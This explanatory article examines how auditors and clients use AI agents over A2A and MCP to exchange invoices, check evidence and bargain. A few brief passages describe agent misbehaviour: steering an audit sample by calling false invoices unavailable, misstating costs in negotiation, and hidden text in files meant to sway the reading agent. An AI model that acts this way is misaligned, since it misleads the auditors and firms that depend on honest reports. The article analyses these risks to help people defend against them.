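| Records wanted | The supplier's original invoice for each of the 40 attached entry numbers |
| Ledger | UK purchase ledger, as copied at 18:00 on 14 January |
| Period | Entries posted to the year to 31 December, whatever the date on the invoice |
| Threshold | More than £10,000 before tax |
| If an invoice is missing | Mark it as missing and list related documents, but do not send one in its place |
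| Deadline | 21 January |
| Questions | One round between the agents, then the audit manager and the financial controller |

### Fetching the files and closing the task

The oven maker's agent accepts the request and gives it a task number. By default, A2A makes the auditor's agent wait for a response until the task ends or needs further input, which is awkward if the financial controller takes a day to approve a file. The auditor's agent can instead ask for an immediate reply, then check back later or have the oven maker's agent notify it of progress.

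Inside the company, the agent calls named tools through MCP, such as one that opens an invoice. The company can enforce its access limits well here, because software can check each tool's name against a list of what the agent may use and hold some calls until a person approves them. Messages between the firms are harder to check this way because they don't name an operation.

The July 2026 version of MCP treats every call as self-contained. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the connection breaks before a result arrives, the agent must resend the request with a new request number. The new version also starts to phase out MCP's logging feature, so firms will need other software to record what their agents did.

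The agent then returns the invoices. The firms should agree to attach a note of origin to each file, giving the ledger entry, the source system, the document number, the time the agent copied the file and the file's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one digit on the invoice changes the code. The auditor can use the hash to show later that the file in the working papers is the one that arrived, but not that the invoice was genuine.

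The files should come with a 40-line list that marks each invoice as sent, missing or withheld. For security, the A2A Protocol specification advises agents not to reveal whether something doesn't exist or is off limits, but the auditor needs to know which. A missing invoice points to poor records, whereas a withheld one means that someone has limited what the auditor can see, which may affect the audit opinion. The agents can follow the specification's advice in their error messages and still record on the list whether an invoice is missing or withheld.

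The auditor's agent replies with a receipt that repeats the number of files and their hashes. The receipt should confirm only that the files arrived, not that they are good enough as evidence. Once an agent marks an A2A task as complete, the task accepts no more messages, so any later question has to go in a new message that refers to the old task. It is simpler for the oven maker's agent to keep the task open until it has the receipt.

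Each firm should keep its own log of the messages it sent and received, the tools its agent called and the approvals its staff gave. The auditor can't rely on the oven maker's system to store the conversation, because A2A lets an agent return a shortened history and delete finished tasks. As Willig and Schreyer note, auditing standards call for a trail that lets an experienced auditor understand what happened and on what basis. Logging the A2A task number with each MCP call makes it much easier to connect a file in the working papers to the search that found it.

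Finally, the oven maker should withdraw the auditor's access or let it expire on the agreed date, because A2A does not cancel the permission when the task ends.

### How coordination fails

The two agents can interpret the same words differently. British invoices usually show a price before and after value added tax, which is normally 20%. An invoice for £9,000 before tax comes to £10,800 with tax, so it belongs on a list of purchases "above £10,000" only if the agent includes tax. Cut-off dates cause similar trouble, for example when a supplier dates an invoice 30 December and the company posts it on 4 January. *The A2A Semantic Layer*, from the business-software company Salesforce, gives an example from sales, in which one agent takes "firm price" to mean final and the other treats it as an opening bid. Salesforce wants industries to agree on standard definitions. Mismatches like these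 often show up in the totals. If one agent counts 655 purchases above the threshold and the other counts 612, they should find out why before the auditor draws a sample.

An incomplete answer can look complete. A search tool may return only its first page of results, and the agent may take that page for the whole list. A2A's task list, for example, returns 50 entries per page by default and never more than 100, so an auditor should be suspicious of a count of exactly 50 or 100. The company may also keep purchases in several places. In PYMNTS's *Agentic B2B Is Here. Are Your Contracts and Invoices Ready?*, an executive at Billtrust, which sells billing software, said companies have three business-management systems on average. An agent that can log in to only two may honestly report that it found everything it could see. The oven maker should list the systems that hold purchases, and its agent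 should report the number of entries from each.

Files can also change during the exchange. A supplier may reissue an invoice, or the finance team may post a late entry after the auditor has drawn the sample. If the oven maker's agent sent a link, the auditor may open a different document in March from the one the auditor's agent read in January. If two copies have the same document number but different hashes, the file has changed. The oven maker's agent should therefore send the file itself and work from a dated copy of the ledger. It should send any corrected invoice as a new version, with the reason for the correction, and leave the old one in place.

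Ordinary network faults cause duplicate requests. When the auditor's agent gets no reply, it asks again, and the oven maker's agent starts a second task. A2A lets agents detect repeats by message number but doesn't require it, and MCP gives a repeated call a new number. The financial controller might then get the same approval request twice, or the auditor might receive 43 files for 40 lines. Worse, a repeated file might fill a line meant for another invoice. The firms' own request number prevents most of this if the oven maker's agent answers a second request numbered PUR-014 with the result of the first.

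Two agents may carry on a pointless exchange that people would usually abandon. In testing, Salesforce found that agents could fall into a loop of agreeing with each other. In its example, a shopper's agent gives up the refund it was sent to get. In an exchange over invoices, the loop is more likely to consist of questions, with each answer prompting another. The number of messages in the log grows, but there are no new files. A limit on rounds, like the one in the last line of the request form, stops the loop. Salesforce also suggests that when both agents are stuck, they send one joint question to people at both firms, setting out each side's view. That would keep the audit manager and the controller from working on different versions of the same problem.

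In the last failure, which leaves the least trace, each agent assumes that the other firm does the checking. The oven maker's agent sends an invoice without checking that it matches the ledger entry, because it assumes the auditor will do that. The auditor's agent sees a signed message and a completed task and assumes that the company has already checked. Both logs look fine unless someone searches them for a record of the comparison. The form should therefore assign each check to one agent, which should record what it compared and what it found. The auditor still has to carry out its own tests, whatever the company's agent reports.

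### One buyer and four suppliers

Even when the agents avoid all these failures, one side can get a bad result. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a purchasing trial by the MACH Alliance, an industry body for modular business software. In the trial, an invented retailer needs 100 tents. Its agent may pay up to $94 each and must keep that limit secret. The agent negotiates over A2A with agents for four invented suppliers.

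The buyer's agent first checks that each supplier's identifier leads to a real cryptographic key, that an issuer the buyer's agent trusts has signed the supplier's credentials, and that one of those credentials allows the supplier's agent to commit the supplier to a deal. The supplier with the lowest advertised prices fails these checks, so the buyer's agent never contacts it. Of the other three, Summit will go down to $86, Cascade to $89 and Alpine only to $95, which is more than the buyer can pay.

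In early tests, when the buyer had only one supplier to negotiate with, it paid an average of $91.88, and in 3 of 20 runs it paid the full $94. Every deal was within the buyer's limits, so any single run looked like a success. The group noticed the weakness only because it ran the negotiation many times.

The group also found that when the buyer's agent negotiated with several suppliers at once, it would accept the first offer within its limits unless a rule prevented it, so the order went to the fastest supplier rather than the cheapest. The group therefore made the agent wait for every supplier's final offer. In the standard run, the agent then chose Cascade at $91.68 a unit over Summit at $92.24, a difference of $56 on the whole order. But Summit would have accepted $86, so the buyer still paid $568 more than it had to.

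Each side kept a signed log that would reveal later changes, and the two logs together could prove what the companies had agreed. The buyer couldn't tell from them that it had overpaid, because Summit's limit was private. Payments above $9,100 also needed a person's approval, and the payment in the standard run was always $9,168. The approver would have had little reason to object, having seen a verified supplier and a price below the ceiling.

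This is the industry body's own account of a prototype. Its working group set up the buyer and all four suppliers and chose their limits, so the prices are weak evidence of what real companies would pay. The finding about speed is easier to trust, because any agent that accepts the first adequate answer will favour whoever replies first. The group has published the code, so others can repeat the runs.

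An auditor's agent could make the same mistake with evidence if it judged each file as it arrived. The oven maker's agent might prove its identity, stay within its mandate and return 40 correctly labelled files, 12 of which are order confirmations because the invoices are missing. The auditor's agent might accept each of the 12. It should wait until every line has a final answer before reviewing all 40 files together, because 12 missing invoices suggest a problem with the company's purchasing records that one missing invoice would not.

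## Checking what the other firm's agent supplies

Suppose the oven maker's staff find the 12 missing invoices and its agent sends the auditor's agent the full set of 40. Every file opens, every hash matches and every line on the list has a document. But one invoice is for £48,000 of steel that nobody delivered. A purchasing manager invented the supplier and has been paying himself through it.

The file came from the company, and nobody altered it on the way. To find the fraud, the auditor has to compare the invoice with something the manager didn't control, such as the log of lorries at the factory gate.

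### Four questions about a file

An auditor can ask whether a file came from the client, whether anyone has altered it, whether the set of files is complete, and whether the content is true. Each of the usual checks covers only some of these questions.

| Check | From the client? | Unaltered? | Complete? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the message | Yes | Only since signing | No | No |
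| Hash of the file | No | Only since hashing | No | No |
| Comparison with other source records | No | Often shows changes | Can show gaps | Partly, as one person may control them all |
| Reply from a bank, supplier or customer | No | Yes, for facts in the reply | Only for what the outsider knows | Usually, unless the outsider is in on it |
| Recomputation | No | No | Shows when items and total disagree | Only the arithmetic |

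A claim that a record is unaltered needs a start date, because a hash taken on 14 January can't show whether anyone changed a supplier's invoice in December. A US auditing rule, reprinted in PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), addresses this for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passed on to its auditor, such as shipping documents. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information or test the company's controls over it.

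A client's agent that turns scanned invoices into text would seem to be part of that processing, so the auditor would need to know what it does to them. However, the PCAOB has softened the testing requirement. Its inspectors won't object if the auditor skips a separate test after concluding that there is at most a remote possibility that a change made the information unreliable. An auditor could probably defend that conclusion for a file the agent copied from a locked archive, but less easily for figures it typed into a summary.

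International standards may also get stricter. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including the one on audit evidence. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it as they do now. The proposal lists five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility), though auditors wouldn't have to work through all five every time. It would also delete a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from a core standard, but it wouldn't require auditors to consider the authenticity of every document. The new rules would take effect about 18 months after the IAASB approves them.

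The proposal also treats information as audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The auditor would therefore still have to test a signed and hashed package from the client's agent before it counted as evidence.

### Where to get the records

The auditor can accept the package from the client's agent, read the client's systems directly, ask outsiders, or ask for a cryptographic proof about data it never sees.

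| Route | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the package | A little computing and some spot checks | The company chose the files and could have made them up |
| Read the client's systems | Setting up access to each system, and the security risk of an outside login | False entries, and records the company keeps elsewhere |
| Ask banks, suppliers and customers | Days or weeks of waiting and chasing | Collusion, and anything the outsider doesn't know |
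| Cryptographic proof | Specialist design and heavy computing | Data that was false or missing from the start |

The package is good enough for routine, low-risk items, and it helps the auditor decide where to look next. Its main weakness is that the auditor gets the records through the client's agent rather than directly. A genuine file can also contain hidden text meant to influence the agent that reads it.

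With direct access, the client's agent no longer chooses which records the auditor sees. The auditor's software can list the purchases itself and see who posted each entry and when. But the invented steel invoice would still be on the list and look like all the others, because the manager entered it in the real system.

Oath CPAs, an American audit firm, connects directly to a client's accounting systems, banking systems and document stores, then tests every transaction. Christina Ho, its chief assurance officer and a former PCAOB board member, described this business model in CFO Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*. Oath does the work after each monthly or quarterly close and charges 25% less than traditional firms. "We want to do machine checking machine," Ho said, with a person still accountable for the audit opinion.

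These are the firm's own claims, and Ho has a business interest in them. She gave no error rates and no comparison with an ordinary audit. She said her biggest concerns about the approach are that AI makes things up and that people accept a system's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. The machine being checked also appears to be mostly the client's accounting software, so Oath's model gives little idea of how to deal with a client's agent.

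Outside confirmation is older than either. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the American standard on the subject, describes it as getting evidence from a "knowledgeable external source". The auditor has to select the items, send the requests and receive the replies, according to a summary by DiDio, Peña and colleagues. So the oven maker's agent may suggest a contact at the bank, but it can't send the request or relay the reply. Some requests ask a customer to reply only if it disagrees with the balance. The standard doesn't accept these as sufficient on their own, since a customer who never opened the letter wouldn't reply either.

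The official notice in the Federal Register (2023) lets the auditor check cash by reading the outsider's information directly instead of asking for a reply. Thomson Reuters gives the example of banks that offer read-only access to balances and transactions. An auditor's agent could check cash this way every day at little extra cost. Suppliers and customers are harder to use, because most have no such service and little reason to answer. But a false supplier will answer promptly. If the auditor wrote to the steel company, for example, the purchasing manager would confirm his own invoice.

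The last route uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true. The oven maker would first publish a short code that fixes every entry in its ledger. It could then prove that the hidden entries add up to the total in the accounts, and any later change to an entry would make the proof fail. Auditors can usually demand to see the ledger, so they may not need such proofs often. The proofs could be more useful to a lender or customer who has no right to see the ledger.

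However, a proof can check out even if the invoices behind it are invented, and it can't cover data that the company left out. Cryptocurrency exchanges' "proof of reserves" reports, some of which use related methods to show that an exchange holds certain assets, have similar limits. The PCAOB warned investors in March 2023 that these reports are not audits. An exchange may have borrowed the assets for the day or owe more than it holds.

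### How many invoices to test

Suppose 1% of a company's invoices are false and the auditor always recognises a false one. If the auditor draws 60 at random from a very long list, each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so:

chance of finding at least one false invoice = 1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

With the 40 invoices in the oven maker's request, the chance is only 33%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs the smallest sample n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05:

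n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 invoices

A shorter list needs a smaller sample. If the oven maker has 600 purchases above £10,000 and six are false, checking 235 gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one false invoice, because each genuine invoice the auditor draws raises the share of false ones among those left. But auditors don't recognise every fake. If they spot 60% of the false invoices they look at, the effective rate of false invoices on the long list drops from 1% to 0.6%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 498 to keep the same 95% chance of catching one.

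Even when all 60 randomly sampled invoices turn out to be genuine, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the list is false. In practice, auditors also test the largest and oddest items, since a single large false invoice can matter more than a hundred small ones.

These calculations hold only if the false invoices are as likely to be drawn as the genuine ones. If the client's agent can steer the sample away from them, the chance of finding one falls from 45% to zero, and the 60 files look the same to the auditor. This can happen even if the agent is honest. Suppose its instructions are to send complete paperwork quickly, and the false invoices have no delivery notes. It may report those invoices as unavailable and offer others, and each substitution removes a false invoice from the test. The auditor should therefore count an unavailable invoice as a failed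 item until someone explains why it is unavailable.

The auditor should take a copy of the list and its hash before picking the random number for the sampling routine. A client that knows the number in advance can arrange the list so that the draw misses certain entries.

### Records that never reach the list

If software can test every invoice, the auditor doesn't need a sample and the arithmetic above no longer matters, but the test covers only what the company recorded. Suppose a haulier billed the oven maker £550,000 for deliveries in December and someone left the bill in a drawer without recording it. The accounts then overstate profit by £550,000, which is above the £500,000 materiality threshold. The auditor's agent could examine all 600 large purchases in the ledger, find nothing wrong with them, and still miss the unrecorded bill.

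To find records missing from the purchase ledger, the auditor has to start with other records and work back to it. The bank's records may show a large payment to the haulier in February. The haulier's statement would list the bill, and the warehouse log would show lorries leaving in December for which the ledger has no freight cost. An agent could be very good at this work, which is mostly tedious matching, as long as the starting records come from outside the ledger.

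Under the American rules on analysing electronic data (Federal Register, 2024), an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve the objective of each. Checking that all 600 recorded purchases have invoices therefore doesn't also count as a search for unrecorded ones.

Using AI to test a whole population also has drawbacks. The FRC warns that the results may be less conclusive about each item than those of traditional testing. For example, software might compare every invoice with its ledger entry, while an auditor checking 40 invoices might also phone a few of the suppliers. And if the software wrongly flags 1% of 200,000 ledger entries, someone has to clear 2,000 queries.

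### What silence is worth, and what an explanation is worth

When the client's agent doesn't produce a document, the auditor has to decide how suspicious to be. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s, and the answer depends on whether the other side can prove what it claims.

Suppose a customer owes the oven maker £1 million. The oven maker knows how much it will recover, while the auditor thinks any amount from nothing to £1 million is equally likely. The oven maker wants the accounts to show as much as possible. It can prove the true amount or stay silent, but it can't forge proof.

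If the auditor valued silence at the average of £500,000, any company that expected more than that would show its proof. The companies still silent would expect £250,000 on average, so those expecting between £250,000 and £500,000 would do better to show their proof too. The argument repeats until only a company that expects nothing has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

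The argument fails if the other side may be silent simply because it has no proof. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that those with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for those with no proof. In the example, if there is a one in ten chance that the company has no proof, any company that expects less than about £240,000 can keep quiet, and the auditor should value its silence at about £240,000. If the chance is one in two, the figure rises to about £414,000.

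In an audit, the auditor should therefore make innocent silence rare. The company has little excuse for failing to find a document if an agent searches every system the company owns and logs each search, but it gains a new excuse if the agent can access only two of its three systems. Unravelling also depends on proof being hard to forge. If a language model can produce a convincing customer letter in seconds, a letter that comes through the client's agent is much weaker evidence than one the customer sends directly to the auditor.

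Some claims can't be proved. For example, the financial controller may just believe that the customer will pay most of what it owes. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. One side knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants the listener to settle on a figure somewhat higher than the truth, and the listener knows this.

Suppose, with the same £1 million debt, that the company would like the auditor to settle on £100,000 more than the true amount. If the auditor believed exact figures, the company would add £100,000 to its report. The auditor would then subtract £100,000, the company would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. In the simplest form of the model, the most the company can credibly convey is whether the amount is below or above £300,000. The auditor then assumes the middle of the reported range, which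 is £150,000 or £650,000. The cutoff is £300,000 because a company that expects exactly that amount would like the auditor to settle on £400,000, which is halfway between those two figures, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the less detail the company can credibly convey. It can distinguish up to five ranges when the gap is £20,000, but its words carry no information when the gap is £250,000 or more. A client's agent might report that the company expects to recover £837,250 and give three paragraphs of reasons, but the auditor should still infer little more than that the amount is high.

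The two theories lead to different tactics. When a record can settle the matter, the auditor should ask for the original and treat an unexplained silence as bad news. When it can't, asking the agent for more explanation probably won't help much. The auditor should instead replace the question with one that a record can settle, such as how much the customer had paid by the end of February.

In both models, each side works out the other's incentives, but an AI agent may not. It might volunteer damaging documents because nobody told it not to, or exaggerate for no purpose. Misleading an auditor also carries criminal penalties, so a manager who makes misleading statements risks more than in the second model.

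### When both checkers make the same mistake

An auditor can have a second agent check the first, but this catches fewer errors if both agents tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each agent misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10 errors in 1,000. If they run on the same model and have the same faults, they can both miss as many as 100 in 1,000, in which case the second check adds nothing.

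Most real cases probably fall in between. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives each error its own chance, α, of getting past a check. The share of errors that gets past k checks is then the average of α^k. For example, 50 of the 1,000 errors might fall in a blind spot, where α is 1, while each of the other 950 has about a 5.3% chance of getting past a check. One check would then miss about 100 errors, two would miss about 53, and ten would still miss the 50 in the blind spot.

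The misread date 06/01 is a plausible example. If both firms' models learned mostly from American text, the company's agent and the auditor's agent may agree on the wrong month.

Researchers have measured how often models share errors, mostly with exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

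The same pattern appears with newer models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. It used file compression to estimate how similar the models' writing was, since two answers that compress much better together than apart share a lot of structure. It then scored how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, with zero meaning no more often than chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers, on their own, had almost no relation to the score, so two agents that phrase and argue things differently may still make the same mistakes.

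Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share errors they are confident about. The test had only 46 questions, so this is weak evidence, though all four models were wrong on six of them.

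Exam questions, unlike most invoices, have tempting wrong options, so the exact percentages may not carry over to audits. But in several datasets, models from different suppliers have shared errors much more often than chance would predict, so an audit firm would be unwise to assume the 1%.

The FRC's guidance suggests having AI review a model's work, preferably using a different model, since models may differ in capabilities and biases. It adds that the same model can also give a meaningful review if the firm prompts it with different priorities. Tieman and Markou's results support the preference for a different model, but suggest that using one removes perhaps half of the problem. The auditor also can't always choose a different model, because it may not know which model the client's agent runs on, so it should ask.

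Better agents may make checking harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers. The checkers had more trouble spotting the errors of stronger models, partly because weaker models' wrong answers contained contradictions that exposed the errors. If client agents improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but the auditor's agent may catch a smaller share of them.

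An audit firm can easily overestimate how well its checks work, because staff often test a checker with errors they planted themselves, such as a total with two digits swapped. The paper on verifier cascades argues for testing the checker on mistakes the first model made, since those are the ones it is likely to miss. The firm could collect errors that the client's agent made last year and see how many its own agent finds. A person should decide what counts as an error. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

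### AuditFlow

Ordinary software with fixed rules doesn't share a language model's blind spots. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such software adds. Its system checks company filings in XBRL, a format that labels each number so software can read it. In the simplest example, a filing reports total assets of 100, but its current assets of 60 and other assets of 45 add up to 105. The system has to find the reported figure and work out what it should have been.

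AuditFlow uses three agents that run on the same model. The first starts from the accounting rules and looks for figures that break them. The second starts from the figures and looks for anything odd. Both can search the filing and the rulebook, and before finishing they normally have to run fixed programs that check signs, sums and breakdowns. If the two disagree, a senior agent without tools tells them what to look at again, for up to three rounds. A formula then combines their reports without using the agents' stated confidence.

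The researchers ran the system on 1,000 known errors from 548 filings by 319 companies. They counted an answer as correct only if it got both the reported figure and the expected figure right.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| AuditFlow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% |
| Fixed checks with no language model | 86.7% |
| One agent with the same tools, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% |

The three agents did far better than one agent alone, but beat the fixed checks by only one percentage point. The gain was 0.3 points with GPT-4o, while another model tied with the checks and three models did worse than the checks alone. When the researchers removed the checks in a smaller test of 300 cases, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1-sol.

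The agents helped more when the fixed checks had gaps. In one version, a program tested a narrower range of figures for wrong signs. Letting agents report errors the programs missed raised accuracy by 14.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 points with GPT-4o, but lowered it by 8.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model. An audit firm would have to test its own model before letting the model overrule the software.

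AuditFlow also shows that two agents can agree and still be wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two junior agents disagreed on only 8 of the 1,000 cases, but the system got 123 wrong, so the agents had agreed on at least 115 of those. The agents counted as agreeing if they gave the same answer on whether there was an error and which rule it broke, so in some of these cases the verdict was right but the numbers were wrong. A firm that sent only disagreements to a person would have missed nearly all of the system's mistakes.

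Wang and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the test. Every case contained an error, so a system that flagged every figure would have got every verdict right. Nobody knows how often AuditFlow would raise a false alarm on a correct filing, and most figures in an audit are correct. AuditFlow also checks only whether a company's numbers are consistent with one another and with the reporting rules, which covers just the recomputation row of the auditor's checks. Before using a similar system on the oven maker's purchases, the auditor would have to run it on a few hundred clean ledgers and count the queries it raised. The auditor would then have to use it alongside records from the bank and the factory gate.

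## Bargaining when each side holds private information

The oven maker and its auditor also have to agree on terms, and each can gain by hiding what it knows. The auditor wants the ledger download on 10 January. The oven maker's finance team can't provide it before the 14th unless people work over the new year, which would cost £8,000 in overtime. Early delivery would save the auditor £20,000, because the staff it has already booked would not sit idle. The oven maker could therefore deliver early in return for a lower audit fee.

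Any fee cut between £8,000 and £20,000 leaves both firms better off than no deal. They have £12,000 to share, and a cut of £14,000 gives each of them £6,000. The deal should cover only the date, since the auditor still needs the same records and has to test them just as thoroughly. Because the deal changes the fee, the agents may only propose it.

### What a false figure earns

In one simple procedure, each agent states its firm's figure and the two set the cut halfway between. The auditor's agent honestly states £20,000. The client's agent can state any figure, because the auditor doesn't know what the overtime would cost.

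| Cost the client claims | Fee cut | Client gains | Auditor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8,000 (true) | £14,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| £18,000 | £19,000 | £11,000 | £1,000 |
| £21,000 | No deal | £0 | £0 |

If the client claims £18,000, the deal still goes through and the client gains £5,000 at the auditor's expense. But a claim of £21,000 is more than early delivery is worth to the auditor, so the deal fails and the firms lose the whole £12,000.

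The client's agent doesn't know where that line is. Suppose it thinks early records will save the auditor either £20,000 or £10,000, with equal chances. An honest claim of £8,000 then earns the client £3,500 on average. A claim of £10,000, the highest that is sure to produce a deal, earns £4,500. A claim of £18,000 earns £5,500, even though half the time it prevents a deal worth £2,000 to the two firms together. An agent told to get the best terms should take that risk, so a deal that would benefit both firms can fail without anyone making a mistake.

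Records can help here too. The oven maker could show the auditor its overtime rota and pay rates. The audit firm's £20,000 is harder to prove because it depends on what else its staff could have done that week.

### Taking turns

People more often bargain by taking turns. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or counters. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a known gain this way if delay left them worse off.

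Assume that both firms know the £8,000 and the £20,000. A firm with a patience of 0.9 (economists call this a discount factor) values a deal one round from now at 90% of the same deal today. If the client makes the first offer:

client's share of the gain = (1 − auditor's patience) ÷ (1 − auditor's patience × client's patience)

When both have a patience of 0.9, the client gets 0.10 ÷ 0.19, or 52.6%, of the £12,000. That is £6,316, which makes the fee cut £14,316 and leaves the auditor £5,684. The auditor can't do better by refusing, because the £6,316 it could claim with the next offer would be worth only 90% as much after the delay, which is again £5,684.

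If the auditor has to assign its staff by tonight, its patience might fall to 0.7. The client's share then rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or 81.1%, and the fee cut rises to about £17,730.

Rubinstein's result holds when each side knows the other's figures and patience, the turns can continue indefinitely, and neither side has a better offer elsewhere. Rational bargainers then settle on the first offer. Limiting the number of rounds can change the split a lot. If both sides have a patience of 0.9 and the limit is ten rounds, a client that opens gets only 34.3%, because the auditor makes the last offer. Firms that cap the rounds to stop their agents from looping should therefore agree on who goes last, or toss a coin.

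One old language model has followed some of these predictions. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item, each knowing the other's limit. When the researchers varied the seller's cost, the seller's share of the gain stayed roughly constant, as the formula implies. The seller always made the first offer, which gave it an advantage. Telling the agents that they were busy and wanted a quick deal also shifted the price.

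### When some loss is unavoidable

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides have private information, some good deals may fail whatever procedure they use. Suppose the client's cost and the auditor's saving are each equally likely to be any amount from zero to £30,000, and each firm knows only its own figure. The two agents submit sealed figures and set the cut halfway between them, but now the client's agent overstates the cost and the auditor's agent understates the saving.

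Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described a stable pair of rules for doing this, also in 1983. The client claims two-thirds of its true cost plus £7,500. The auditor admits to two-thirds of its true saving plus £2,500. Neither can gain by changing its rule if the other doesn't change.

If the overtime costs the client £8,000 and saves the auditor £20,000, the client claims a cost of £12,833, the auditor admits to a saving of £15,833, and they agree on £14,333. If the overtime cost £14,000 instead, the client would claim £16,833 and there would be no deal, although the firms could have shared a gain of £6,000. They reach a deal only when the saving exceeds the cost by at least £7,500. Across all the possible figures, they miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these have smaller gains, so the firms lose only 16% of the total gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure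 would do better on average in this case.

Their theorem has several conditions:

- Each side's figure can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- One side's figure gives no clue to the other's.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part after learning its own figure.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

If one of these conditions fails, the loss may disappear. For example, if the overtime can't cost more than £11,000 and early records always save at least £15,000, the firms can fix the cut at £13,000 and neither gains by lying. They could also agree on a procedure in the autumn, before either knows its figure. In theory, the right set of payments can then secure every worthwhile deal, as long as neither firm can back out in January.

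Deng and colleagues also tested agents that didn't know each other's limits. The agents traded about 92% of the time, while theorists studying related models put the upper limit at around 74%. The researchers note that no existing theory matches their set-up exactly. The theorem also assumes that both sides bluff whenever it benefits them. Agents that concede too easily can close more deals than rational bargainers would, at their own firms' expense.

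### Nine models in a supply negotiation

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a much larger test of 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller thinks the two are equally likely. The agents take turns for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

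A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because a seller who knew the truth would ask for more. Liang and Xu judged the agents' performance against a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side makes its best move at every point and revises its beliefs sensibly after each offer. For example, when the seller opens in this equilibrium, a buyer with high demand accepts the first offer, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts.

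The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu grouped the models by strength.

| Models | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible value created | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
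| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | None |

The agents created nearly all the value they could have. Most of the lost value came from ordering the wrong quantity, and a smaller share came from failed deals. The flagship models negotiated for more rounds than the weaker ones but reached better contracts.

The agents did worse when each extra round carried a penalty, keeping only 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Delay alone reduced the value by between 21% and 34%, depending on how patient the two sides were. But Liang and Xu chose those penalties, and in some runs one side lost 60% of its remaining profit with every round. They treat this as a stress test, since a round between agents takes seconds. Delay would matter more to the oven maker if its financial controller had to approve every offer.

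Patience affected how the agents divided the value, but less than theory predicts, so the splits were closer to even. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40%, compared with the roughly 13% that theory predicts. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%.

The split also varied with the company that made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. A stronger model tended to do better than a weaker one from the same company. Liang and Xu also paired flagship models from different companies, and swapping which model sold and which bought moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm that has tested its agent only against a copy of itself therefore knows little about how it will do against another firm's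 agent.

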